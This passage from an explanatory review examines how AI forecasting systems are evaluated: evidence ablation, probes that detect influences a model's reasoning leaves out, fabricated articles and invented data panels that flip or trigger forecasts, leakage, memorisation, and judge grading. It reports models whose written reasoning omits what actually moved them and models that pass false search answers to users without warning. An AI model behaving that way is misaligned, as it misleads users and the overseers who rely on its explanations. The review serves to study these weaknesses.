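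A better-calibrated forecaster can be more vulnerable to bad evidence. Lu and Zhang improved a forecaster by telling it to consider base rates and by keeping only the most relevant articles. Its ECE fell from 0.343 to 0.242 and its Brier score from 0.250 to 0.184. They then added five fabricated articles per question, all supporting Yes. After subtracting the effect of adding neutral articles, the improved forecaster moved 22 points towards Yes and the original moved 18. The stricter filter had removed a larger share of the genuine articles than of the fabricated ones. On average, 3.7 of the 5 articles it kept were fabricated, compared with 4.1 of 10 for the original forecaster.

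When the fabricated articles supported No, they improved the original forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.217. Only 15% of the events happened, and the forecaster had been giving them far too high a probability, so lowering its forecasts made them more accurate even though the reports were false. These were weak forecasters, since forecasting 15% every time would have scored 0.127.

Sarfati and colleagues also propose using the probe as a "lie detector" for written reasoning. Across removals and injections combined, changes in the probe's estimate correlated at 0.565 with changes in the stated probability. They contrast this with the 0.215 correlation for the reasoning text, but that figure covers only removals. Including injections, which usually changed the forecast, may have made the probe's correlation look stronger.

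In the 107 silent cases, the probe's reading moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the model registered an influence that its reasoning left out. But if the probe read the same runs that produced the probabilities, a chance difference between runs could have moved both. The term "lie detector" also suggests intent to deceive, which unchanged text does not show.

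Other methods of reading activations have done poorly on a related task. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent three tools that describe a model's activations in words, and had it predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. With any of the tools, the agent did no better than one that saw only the transcript. A probe trained for one narrow purpose may still work, but it requires access to the activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give to outside users.

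### How much of the forecast precedes the reasoning

If a model settles on its forecast before writing its reasoning, it can't have reached the forecast through that reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues tested for this on a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. They inserted an empty reasoning section after the prompt, which forced the model to answer immediately, and compared that answer with the one it gave most often after reasoning freely.

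The immediate answer and the answer after reasoning matched on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two other sets of questions drawn from Al Jazeera news. On the test questions, the confidence stated with each answer had a correlation of 0.90. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the answer after reasoning was correct in 4% of cases and was the same wrong answer in 72%.

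A match of 67% may be closer to full agreement than it looks, because the model's answers to the same question can vary between runs. For the 8B model, a single reasoned answer matched the model's most common answer at most 66% of the time, and less often as the researchers increased the randomness of its output. The 32B model has no equivalent figure, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The result suggests that the reasoning often explains an answer the model would have given without it. The model may still have used its sources, because the articles were already in the prompt and a model can use them before it writes any reasoning.

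Agents that search while forecasting may be different, because they find new evidence after their first forecast. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes agents that periodically condense what they have found into a short statement of belief. Their forecasts generally improved from the first statement to the last. Researchers would learn little about such an agent from forced answering unless they repeated it after each search.

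### The Martingale Score

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests reasoning without changing sources or waiting for outcomes. The method relies on the principle that rational forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way their own probabilities will move. Someone who says 60% today but expects to say 70% after thinking it over should say 70% now. In probability theory, a martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value.

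Let b be the probability before a step of reasoning and Δb the change during that step. For a rational forecaster, the average change is zero whatever the starting point:

E[Δb | b] = 0

The Martingale Score M is the slope of a straight line fitted to the changes, with the starting probabilities on the horizontal axis:

M = Cov(Δb, b) / Var(b)

The covariance in the numerator equals E[Δb · b] − E[Δb] · E[b]. If the average change is zero at every starting probability, both terms are zero, and so is M. A positive M means higher starting probabilities tend to be followed by larger increases, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If M is 0.04, a forecast that starts at 80% will on average gain 2.4 percentage points relative to one that starts at 20%.

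He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers, using three system prompts. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations in which a model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on contested opinions. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

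Combinations with Martingale Scores further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. On forecasting questions, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than that, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one slightly worse. However, the models are now old, and the comparison alone can't show that entrenchment caused the errors.

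GPT-4o supplied the probabilities by reading each step of the reasoning and estimating how likely the event now looked. This introduces measurement error, which Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show can make a rational forecaster look irrational. If an error makes the starting probability look too high, the change that follows looks too low. For a rational forecaster, random errors with variance σₑ² in starting probabilities whose true variance is σ_b² give an expected score of about

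M = −σₑ² / (σ_b² + σₑ²)

If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the true probabilities had one of 0.3, M would be −0.10. Random errors of this kind therefore can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, though a consistent bias in GPT-4o's reading might.

After correcting for measurement error, Akke and colleagues found the opposite pattern in five newer models, including GPT-5.4. The models chose biochemical experiments, received the results and chose again. Their scores were negative, meaning that they overreacted to new data. The two findings are compatible because the models He and colleagues studied were mostly thinking further about information they already had. A model might hold its view more firmly as it reasons but still abandon it too readily when a new result or article arrives.

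The Martingale Score doesn't measure whether that article is true. A forecaster who ignores every source and never changes a probability gets a perfect score of zero. The score is also zero if false reports push forecasts up and down equally often at every starting probability.

### Newer models

Sarfati and colleagues' removal test used a model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) ran a similar test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6-Terra. The models read the plans of 250 clinical trials, forecast whether each would be completed or stop early, and quoted up to five passages as evidence. Shen then deleted the quoted passages and, separately, the same number of random passages of similar length.

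Deleting the passages each model had quoted as evidence moved DeepSeek's forecasts only 1.4 times as much as deleting random passages, and GPT's only 1.2 times as much. For 37% of the trials, DeepSeek gave exactly the same probability after all the evidence it had cited was deleted. For comparison, Shen built a simple statistical model whose explanation lists the actual terms in its calculation, and the same ratio for that model was 2.6.

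The passages the language models quoted were therefore not much more important to their forecasts than random passages. But a trial plan often states the same fact in several places, so removing a quotation might not remove the information. Any variation between runs would also push the ratio towards 1. When the models instead estimated how many participants a trial would have, their ratios were 1.8 to 1.9, as high as the statistical model's.

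The models were also poor at forecasting completion, with balanced accuracies of 61% and 63%, where guessing gives 50%. A more accurate model would not necessarily depend more on its evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) reports that in fact-checking, too, a model's accuracy does not always reflect how much it depends on evidence, and that training on examples with the evidence removed makes models depend on it more.

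The evidence from stronger models is clearer for adding a source. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.20 and GLM-5.3 Flash. They placed one fabricated article above four genuine ones and measured how often it reversed forecasts that had pointed the opposite way from the article. On 183 questions about share prices, it reversed between 75% and 97% of these forecasts, depending on the model. On questions from prediction markets, it reversed 74% overall and 51% for sport, the lowest share of any topic.

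Given the controls, chance or the mere presence of another article is unlikely to explain this. When three of the models were re-run without the false article, they reversed 17% of opposing share-price forecasts. Adding a genuine article to the share-price questions changed 22% of decisions, while adding a fabricated one changed 64%.

A language model also read the forecasters' written reasons. When a system searched once and forecast once, it gave the invented event as its reason in 95% of forecasts and questioned whether the event had happened in only 6%. This agrees with the results from the 8B model. Forecasters usually disclose a false article that has changed their forecast, but they rarely doubt it.

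Even when an AI system flags a problem with its sources, its forecast may not reflect that problem. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt the AIA Forecaster, one of the top systems on ForecastBench. In this system, a supervisor reviews the forecasts of ten agents. In 29% of runs with a false article, the supervisor noted that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. Yet it replaced the agents' average in only 10 of 300 runs, because the system's rules let it do so only when its confidence was high. In another test, the forecasters read two fabricated articles that supported opposite outcomes. Their written reasons mentioned the conflict 83% of the time, but none of the 614 hedged on whether the price would rise or fall.

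Average accuracy did not show any of this. On the share-price questions, the forecasters predicted the direction correctly 48% of the time without the false articles and 52% with them, a difference within the margin of error. Zhang and Stadie had fixed the direction of each article before they knew the outcome, and about half turned out to point the right way. Accuracy rose from 46% to 86% when the article pointed the right way and fell from 50% to 15% when it pointed the wrong way.

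## Invented data that changes a system's decision

The forecasters that read false articles had to give a probability, but a system that advises people can also decline to forecast, which is the more honest response to some questions. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested whether showing models market data makes them answer questions they would otherwise decline, and whether the data has to be true to have that effect.

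### Questions that nobody can answer in advance

The main experiment used 40 questions about whether a share would close higher ten trading days later, and in half of them it did. All the dates came after the models' training ended, so no model could have memorised an outcome. The direction of a price over such a short period is close to a coin flip, and no search can reveal it, so Aggarwal treats declining to answer as the correct choice.

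The prompt told the model that it was helping an analyst's client and offered three options. It could answer with a probability, call a search tool that returns nothing later than the current date, or decline because no tool or analysis can reliably predict the outcome. Aggarwal counts a model as committed if it chose to answer, whatever probability it gave. The full panel in the table below contains technical indicators, which traders calculate from past prices and trading volumes.

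| What 12 models saw | Committed |
| --- | --- |
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A full panel of indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The last row shows that the models mostly did not respond to a panel when its data was plainly about something else.

The 54.0% includes very cautious answers. Commitment with the full panel is 7.5% if only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% are counted. A forecast of 52% on a coin flip is not reckless, and a forecasting tournament would require a number. The experiment therefore measures how readily models offer a forecast when they could decline, not how overconfident they are.

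### Real and invented panels

A second experiment, on 24 events, used four panels of real or invented data. The thin panel had real prices and two indicators, and the real panel added several more indicators and a label for the state of the market. For the partly invented panel, Aggarwal replaced the six technical figures with the same asset's values from an earlier date. The wholly invented panel also had false prices and a false market label. Aggarwal made these consistent with each other so that no arithmetic check would expose them.

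| Panel | All 12 models | Three Claude models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thin, real | 24.5% | 1.4% |
| Full, real | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| Full, partly invented | 38.3% | 51.4% |
| Full, wholly invented | 36.8% | 40.3% |

The prompts behind the 24.5% rate contained a small panel, though Aggarwal sometimes describes it as the rate with no panel. The experiment therefore compares more data with less. A separate test of seven models on cryptocurrency prices included prompts with no indicators. Commitment rose from 0% with no indicators to 5% with two, 32% with four and 50% with seven.

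The wholly invented panel produced almost the same commitment as the real one, with a difference of −0.8 points (90% interval −4.5 to +2.7). This is not very surprising, because the models could not tell the two panels apart. Last month's figures for an asset look just like this month's, and the test ended with the model's first decision, so no model could compare the panel with search results.

Commitment rose by 12 to 14 points from the thin panel to the full ones, even though the extra indicators, true or false, carried almost no information about the future price. Someone who controls a system's data feed could therefore use invented figures to get it to commit to a forecast, and the decision would look the same as one based on real figures.

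The damage from invented data is easier to see when a question has a known answer. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, replaced the correct answer in web search results with a plausible wrong one. Fourteen models repeated the false answer 68% of the time on average, and 56% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, still repeated it about half the time. Some models' reasoning included doubts about the search result, or even the correct answer, but their replies gave the user the false answer without a warning. An ordinary accuracy score would detect these errors, but only if the evaluator knows the right answer.

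### Which models changed their decision

The average over 12 models combines three very different groups. Two OpenAI models and Google's Gemma answered 88% to 100% of the time whichever panel they were given, and they account for nearly all of the 24.5% commitment rate with the thin panel. Four models never answered, although one of them, Qwen3.7-plus, gave unreadable output on 75% of its prompts, which Aggarwal counted as not answering. The three Claude models changed most, and by my calculation they account for about three-quarters of the rise in commitment from the thin panel to the wholly invented one. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B changed only a little.

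This grouping may not hold for other questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 committed on 46% of the full real panels in this experiment, but on none of the questions in a later experiment about cryptocurrency, sport and weather. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 12.5% to 86%. Because this experiment covered 24 events and the rates changed so much between experiments, the results are weak evidence about which developer's models are safest.

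The later experiment tested whether the effect extends beyond shares. Commitment rose from 9% with the bare question to 35% with the fullest panel for cryptocurrency, from 4% to 37% for sport and from 9% to 56% for weather. The weather result is doubtful because the panel included a rain probability from a set of weather models, and such forecasts have some skill even ten days ahead. A model that repeated the panel's 24% chance of rain may have been right to do so, but Aggarwal counted that answer as a failure.

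Sport has a similar problem. In Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, four AI assistants each picked the correct result (a win for either side or a draw) in 65% to 68% of 104 football matches, so a match forecast can be worth having. Aggarwal's case is strongest for shares and cryptocurrency, where the outcomes are known and close to evenly split.

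### Answerable questions and simple strategies

A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on a test made up only of unanswerable ones. Aggarwal therefore added questions that anyone could answer by reading the same panels, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. The 12 models answered 859 of these 864 questions, got one wrong and never declined. They could evidently read the data and were not generally reluctant to answer.

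To combine the two kinds of question, Aggarwal used a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of unanswerable questions declined − share of answerable questions declined

A system that always declines scores 0 (1 − 1), as does one that always answers (0 − 0). Grok 4.3 scored 0.88 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.12.

Aggarwal also calculated what other simple strategies would score. Every unanswerable question contained the word "will" and none of the answerable ones did, so a program could get a perfect J by declining every question with that word, without assessing whether it could be answered. Another planned measure was the percentage of right actions minus the percentage of wrong ones, with a target of 42. Aggarwal dropped this measure because three-quarters of the questions were unanswerable, so always declining would have scored 75 − 25 = 50.

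The shortcut matters most for the last part of the study, in which Aggarwal trained a small 3-billion-parameter model to decline. The 540 training cases were mostly about dice, coins and timers. After training, the model never committed on the original 40 share questions.

Aggarwal wrote 240 more questions to rule out the shortcut, and in these the tense did not indicate whether a question could be answered. Some asked about future events that can be calculated, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. Others asked about present facts that nobody can see, such as the number showing on a covered die. The model declined all the questions about the present and none of those about the future.

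However, the training was fragile. When the required format left no room for written reasoning, the model often called the search tool instead of declining. One training run with a slightly different recipe produced a model that answered all 48 unanswerable cryptocurrency and weather questions, with probabilities an average of 18.5 percentage points away from 50%.

### Which checks caught the failure

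On the original share questions, the average distance between the stated probability and 50% rose only from 4.7 points with the bare question to 7.7 with the full panel. Aggarwal concludes that the panel changed the models' actions much more than their beliefs. But the prompt told models to give a probability only if they chose to answer, so the first average probably covers about 30 forecasts and the second about 260, from a different mix of models. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much any one model's belief changed. In other settings, evidence does raise stated confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search makes agents overconfident, perhaps because a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it supports the answer.

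For the forecasts made with the full panel, some checks looked reassuring and others did not:

| Check on 257 forecasts | Result | Benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average forecast | 49.1% | 50.6% of events happened |
| ECE with 5 bins | 0.079 | 0 is perfect |
| ECE with 10 bins | 0.211 | 0 is perfect |
| Brier score | 0.281 | 0.250 for always saying 50% |
| Brier skill score | −0.124 | 0 for always stating the base rate |
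| Ranking of outcomes | 0.346 | 0.5 for chance |

The average forecast was almost exactly right because errors in opposite directions cancelled. When the models' forecasts were between 55% and 65%, the price rose 35% of the time, and when they were between 35% and 45%, it rose 67% of the time. Wide bins hide these errors in the same way. Forecasts of 42% and 58% both fall in a bin that runs from 40% to 60%, where their average looks accurate. With ten bins, they fall in different bins, and the calibration error nearly triples.

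The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of someone who always states the base rate, so a negative value means the forecaster did worse than that. The ranking figure of 0.346 means that when one event happened and another did not, the models usually gave the higher probability to the one that did not. Resolution, from Murphy's decomposition, would not show this, because it squares the differences between bins, so a forecaster who reliably ranks events backwards scores as well as one who reliably ranks them correctly.

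In the table, this failure shows up in the Brier score, the skill score and the ranking, but not in the coarser checks. Those three measures are all calculated from stated probabilities, which contradicts Aggarwal's claim that evaluations of stated probabilities cannot detect the failure.

The Brier score may have revealed the problem partly by luck, though. If each price really had a 50% chance of rising, forecasts this close to 50% should have scored only about 0.01 worse than a forecast of exactly 50%, but the actual gap was 0.031. The models mostly followed recent price trends, and the shares they expected to rise mostly fell. If the trends had continued, the same behaviour would have scored better than a forecast of 50%. Counting how often models answered would have revealed the problem whichever way prices moved.

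There is also less evidence here than 257 forecasts suggest, because they concern only 40 events and the models agreed with one another 90% of the time. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found the same tendency in simulated markets, where ten language-model traders were all right or all wrong more often than independent traders would be. For N forecasts, with m per event and a correlation of ρ between forecasts of the same event, the equivalent number of independent forecasts is roughly

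N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Agreement of 90% on evenly split outcomes corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8. At that correlation, with 6.4 forecasts per event, the 257 forecasts carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The published interval for the ranking, 0.280 to 0.413, is about what a standard formula gives for 257 independent forecasts. For 48, the interval would be about 0.19 to 0.50, so the ranking may have been no worse than chance. The Brier result is more reliable because its interval accounts for repeated events, and the models still scored worse than a constant 50% forecast, by 0.008 to 0.056.

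### Confidence and action

The models could often recognise an unanswerable question when asked. Aggarwal had them classify each question before acting, and with the full panel they called the outcome irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time. They then answered fewer than 1% of the questions they had classified that way. The instruction to classify first cut commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%.

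Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found a related gap when models placed bets. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities on 366 Metaculus questions. In a separate conversation, they showed each model a market price and asked it to bet up to $100 in line with its own estimate. For someone who wants to maximise the long-run growth of their money, thinks an event has probability p and sees a lower market price m, the best share to stake on Yes is

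(p − m) / (1 − m)

A forecaster who gives the rate cut 80% when the market gives it 70% should therefore stake a third of the money. In every test, the models bet on the side favoured by their stated probability at most 79% of the time, and in many tests the GPT models chose the other side more than half the time. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin, so the arithmetic was not the problem.

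Some of these reversals are probably harmless. If a model's forecast is 51% and the market price is 50%, a small variation between runs is enough to switch the side it bets on. Deference to the market explains the reversals less well, because moving a forecast part of the way towards the market price should shrink the bet without reversing it. Pal and colleagues also accept that the confidence they elicited from the model may not be the belief it acts on, if it has a stable belief at all.

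Better-calibrated models did not reliably act more consistently. Across Pal and colleagues' tests, which also covered searching for answers and responding to a user's objections, the correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from at most seven models, all now old, but it gives no reason to expect a system with a low ECE to act on its probabilities.

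Confidence does guide some decisions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) let models abstain from factual multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o's confidence predicted its abstentions far better than question difficulty did. When the researchers altered the activations associated with confidence in Gemma 3 27B, the abstention rate ranged from 66.5% at the lowest setting to 7.0% at the highest. Their prompt advised the models to abstain if no answer was clearly correct. Aggarwal's prompt gave no such advice, and in pilot runs a reminder that 50 means a coin flip suppressed the effect. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how a prompt presents the options.

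Reasoning may narrow the gap too. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a small open model navigate a maze described in text. They estimated its beliefs from its activations and its preferences from its moves, then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move under those beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after, even though the estimates of the model's position became less precise.

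In the World Cup experiment, newer models made similar forecasts but bet on them differently. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and their Brier scores, added over the three possible results, ranged only from 0.471 to 0.483. Their returns on virtual bets ranged from −18% for Claude to +10% for Grok. Grok staked more when it was more confident, while Claude staked slightly less and often backed underdogs. The returns are a poor guide to skill, because backing an underdog can be rational if the odds are long enough, and favourites did unusually well in this tournament. Betting $100 on the market's favourite in every match would also have returned 10%.

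## Scoring the outcome, the sources and the reasoning of a forecast separately

Testing a forecaster by removing or adding sources requires running it many times. Grading the evidence it submits with its answer takes fewer runs. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that does this, with separate scores for the outcome, the sources and the reasoning.

### How WorldReasoner works

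The benchmark uses questions whose outcomes are already known, so it can score a forecast immediately. Each question has a simulated date, normally halfway between the day the question opened and the day it resolved. A filter called the Temporal Gateway hides every stored article dated on or after the simulated date. In the central-bank example, an agent with a simulated date of 1 June could read about the governor's May speech but not about the decision on 18 June.

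The agent submits an answer, a probability, its sources and a rationale. In some settings it must also draw a causal graph, a diagram of dated events with arrows showing which events made others more or less likely.

Other AI agents, which know the outcome, collect articles on what led to it and build a reference graph from them. They rate how strongly each event affected the outcome and how confident they are in that rating, both from 0 to 1. The five events with the highest product of the two ratings are the key events, and the articles used to build the graph form the hindsight set.

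The outcome score is accuracy, alongside the Brier and logarithmic scores. The evidence score is source precision:

Source precision = |C ∩ H| / |C|

C is the set of articles the agent opened or cited, H is the hindsight set, and vertical bars denote the number of articles in a set. An agent that opened or cited four articles, three of them in the hindsight set, scores 75%.

The reasoning score is key-event recall, the share of key events that also appear in the agent's graph:

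Key-event recall = (1/|K|) Σ 1[an event in the agent's graph matches e]

The sum runs over every event e in K, the set of key events. The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Two events match if their descriptions use similar enough words and their dates are within seven days of each other. An agent that finds one of the five key events scores 20%.

### What search and graphs added

The benchmark has 345 questions, 97 from the prediction market Polymarket and 248 from news articles, and it stores 14,141 articles. Chi and colleagues tested six models on 120 of the questions. For each model, they excluded questions that opened before its training data ended, which left 525 forecasts in each of six settings.

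| Setting | Accuracy | Source precision | Key-event recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No articles | 58.7% | – | – |
| No articles, causal graph | 56.6% | – | 4.9% |
| Stored articles | 68.8% | 62.9% | – |
| Stored articles, causal graph | 64.4% | 58.5% | 9.8% |
| The same, one day before resolution | 74.7% | 68.4% | 14.4% |
| Live web access, causal graph | 88.8% | – | 10.5% |

Access to articles raised accuracy by 10 points. Having to draw a graph as well lowered it by 4.4 points. Accuracy fell for all six models, but these results aren't independent because the models share many of the same questions. Chi and colleagues suggest that agents can identify the relevant events and still misjudge how they affect the probability.

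GPT-4o shows a related problem. With articles, its accuracy rose from 53.4% to 59.3%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.258 to 0.273.

The last row is the best argument for separate scores. An agent with live web access could look up many of the outcomes, so it was 14 points more accurate than an agent forecasting one day before resolution, but it recovered fewer of the key events.

### When memory passes for forecasting

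A model can also know an outcome from its training data. GPT-5.4, whose training data ended in August 2025, answered 69.2% of all 120 questions correctly without any articles. Its accuracy was 52.7% on the 55 questions that opened after that month and, by calculation, 83% on the other 65. Chi and colleagues present the drop as a case of memorised facts being mistaken for forecasting.

Memorised outcomes may account for some of GPT-5.4's 69.2%, but the filter uses the date a question opened, and most of the benchmark's questions resolved between December 2025 and February 2026. GPT-5.4 can't have memorised an outcome from December, even if the question had been open since June. It may have known more about the background to the older questions, or they may have been easier. Gemini 3 Pro scored nearly as high, with 66.7% on 108 questions, and it could not have memorised any of the outcomes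 because its training data ended in January 2025, before all of those questions opened.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that the problem is general. They scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's training data ended. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones. A likely reason is that a model's information about the world is more current just after its training ends than a year later. Memorised outcomes can't explain the difference, because every question resolved after the training data ended.

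Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone cannot distinguish memorised outcomes from this legitimate knowledge. If a model has a Brier score of 0.15 on older questions, its score without memorised outcomes might have been 0.15 or any worse score, and adding questions doesn't narrow that range.

A known training cutoff can help show whether a model is relying on memorised outcomes. Legitimate knowledge should become outdated gradually, while memorised outcomes stop abruptly at the cutoff, so a sudden worsening there suggests memorisation. Compared with forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made in real time, GPT-5.5's Brier score worsened by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). For GPT-5.4, the change at the August 2025 cutoff was 0.037, but the interval of −0.015 to 0.158 is compatible with anything from no memorisation to a lot of it.

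Even a vague memory of the outcome can improve a score considerably. Suppose a model would forecast 60% without the memory and the event happens, for a penalty of 0.16. If the memory moves the forecast halfway towards 100%, the penalty falls by three-quarters, to 0.04. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the truth removes a share w(2 − w) of the penalty.

To test this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but left the outcomes in for only one. A single document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 such documents improved it by 0.063. The formula predicted the improvement well except on the hardest questions, where it overestimated the improvement.

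Telling a model to ignore what it learned after the forecast date does not replace using questions whose answers it has not learned. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested that instruction on nine models and 470 Metaculus questions and found that it failed.

### Later information in old search results

Even a model with no memory of the outcome can find it in a search. Many tests on past questions rely on a search engine's date filter to prevent this. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on about 390 Metaculus questions. Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff date for 71% of the questions, and a page that directly revealed the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%. A language model graded the pages, and its grades matched those of human reviewers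 on 76% of a sample.

The pages leaked information from after their listed dates. A missile database from 2017 had entries up to 2023 because its owners kept updating it. A 2016 article had a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

On 93 questions for which Google had revealed the answer, a forecaster that read only pages without leaked information had a Brier score of 0.242 (lower is better), about the same as with no pages. When it read the pages that leaked major information, it scored 0.108, and someone who saw only that score would think it an excellent forecaster.

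WorldReasoner avoids live search by storing its articles in advance, so every agent sees the same collection. But the gateway depends on the articles' dates. If the benchmark's builders collected an article after the event and its publisher had already updated it, the gateway would let the new text through under the original date.

### What source precision measures

If source precision measured the quality of the evidence behind a forecast, one would expect correct forecasts to score higher on it. They did, but by very different amounts:

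| Setting and measure | Correct forecasts | Incorrect forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles only, source precision | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Articles and graph, source precision | 62.6% | 48.0% |
| Articles and graph, key-event recall | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| One day before resolution, source precision | 70.1% | 64.8% |
| One day before resolution, key-event recall | 15.0% | 12.9% |

With articles only, the sources behind incorrect forecasts were almost as relevant as those behind correct ones. A large gap appeared only when agents also drew a graph, and it varied by model. Gemini 3 Pro's source precision was 74.4% for correct forecasts and 45.3% for incorrect ones, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had slightly better sources for its incorrect forecasts. These differences are uncertain because each model had only 20 to 50 incorrect forecasts.

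The gap may also come partly from how the benchmark chooses its hindsight set, because the agents that collect those articles know the outcome and look for its causes. Suppose the central bank cuts its rate. On 1 June, an article about rising food prices was a good reason to doubt a cut, but it doesn't help explain the cut, so it may not be in the hindsight set. A forecaster who relied on it would be wrong and would also lose source precision, even though using the article was reasonable. If the bank had held rates, the same article might have counted as an excellent source.

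The score also requires exact article matches. If the hindsight set contains one agency's report of the governor's speech and the agent reads another agency's report of the same speech, that counts as a miss.

The score can also be too high. It counts every article that an agent opened, even if the article didn't affect the forecast. Only a test such as evidence ablation could show whether it did. The score doesn't compare the article with what the agent said about it, and it counts both articles when two repeat the same report.

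Some matches will also happen by chance. The benchmark stores an average of 41 articles per question, and each reference graph must draw on at least 20. If a question had exactly 41 articles and 20 were in the hindsight set, an agent picking articles at random would average 49%. The actual chance rate depends on how many articles the questions share and how many are older than the simulated date, but a source precision of 62.9% may be much closer to chance than it looks.

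Key-event recall is limited in a different way, because some key events may happen after the simulated date. An agent forecasting on 1 June can include an inflation report from 12 June only by predicting it. This helps explain why recall was below 15% in every setting. Strict word matching also lowered recall. In the setting with articles and a graph, recall rose from 9.8% to 14.2% when paraphrases counted as matches.

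The reference graphs also contain evidence-level failures. Human reviewers checked 492 of their events, accepted 68.3%, rejected 23.0% for factual errors and left 8.7% undecided. Among the rejected events, 60 had descriptions that the cited article did not support, 27 had the wrong date and 26 appeared to be invented. If key events are as unreliable as the rest, about one in twenty is invented and about as many have the wrong date. An agent can therefore lose credit for leaving out something that never happened, or for dating a real event correctly. Because of these errors, Chi and colleagues treat the graphs as an approximate reference.

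### A judge that reads only the reasoning

Prophet Arena bases its main score on the probability alone and scores the reasoning separately. Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 grade each model's written reasoning from 1 to 5 on its choice of sources, the evidence it took from them, how it combined that evidence, how it treated uncertainty and how clearly the probability followed from the reasoning. GPT-5 averaged 3.88 and Llama 4 Scout averaged 2.68. The models differed most in how they combined the evidence. GPT-5 scored 4.14 on this, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.19.

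The top mark on sources requires every fact to come from an authoritative source, with no broken links, but the published procedure has no step in which the judge opens a link. GPT-4o searched the web and wrote a three-sentence summary of each source, and the forecasters worked only from those summaries. An error in a summary could therefore go undetected in both the forecast and its grading because nobody compared the summary with the original page.

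This is a realistic risk. For a question about the price of Bitcoin on 4 July 2025, one summary described the price as testing $70,000 and another described support at $104,000 to $106,000. At most one of them could have been accurate for that day. A judge might notice the conflict if the forecaster mentioned it, but a rationale that cited only the first summary could look well sourced.

Yang and colleagues compared the judge's grades with people's on 170 examples. The grades differed by about 0.4 points on average, and on every scale at least 94% of the human grades were within one point of the judge's. However, the people applied the same instructions to the same reasoning, so their agreement shows that the judge grades writing much as people do, not that the sources were accurate.

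The judge also graded reasoning that the models wrote in response to a more detailed prompt. That prompt barely changed the Brier scores, and Yang and colleagues conclude that it mainly produced a structured summary. The grades may therefore reflect how well a model can explain a forecast it would have made anyway.

### Recording the calculation

A forecaster can make its reasoning easier to check by showing how each piece of evidence changes the probability. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built a system called AuditForecast that does this. It first chooses a quantitative model, looks up the numbers that the model needs and calculates a base probability p₀. It then searches for factors that the model leaves out, and merges those with a common cause to avoid double counting. Each remaining factor i gets an odds multiplier LRᵢ, which is above 1 if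 it favours Yes and below 1 if it favours No. The final odds are

o = p₀/(1 − p₀) × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

and the forecast is o/(1 + o). This is the same arithmetic that took the central-bank forecast from even odds to 3 to 1 after one report of the governor's speech.

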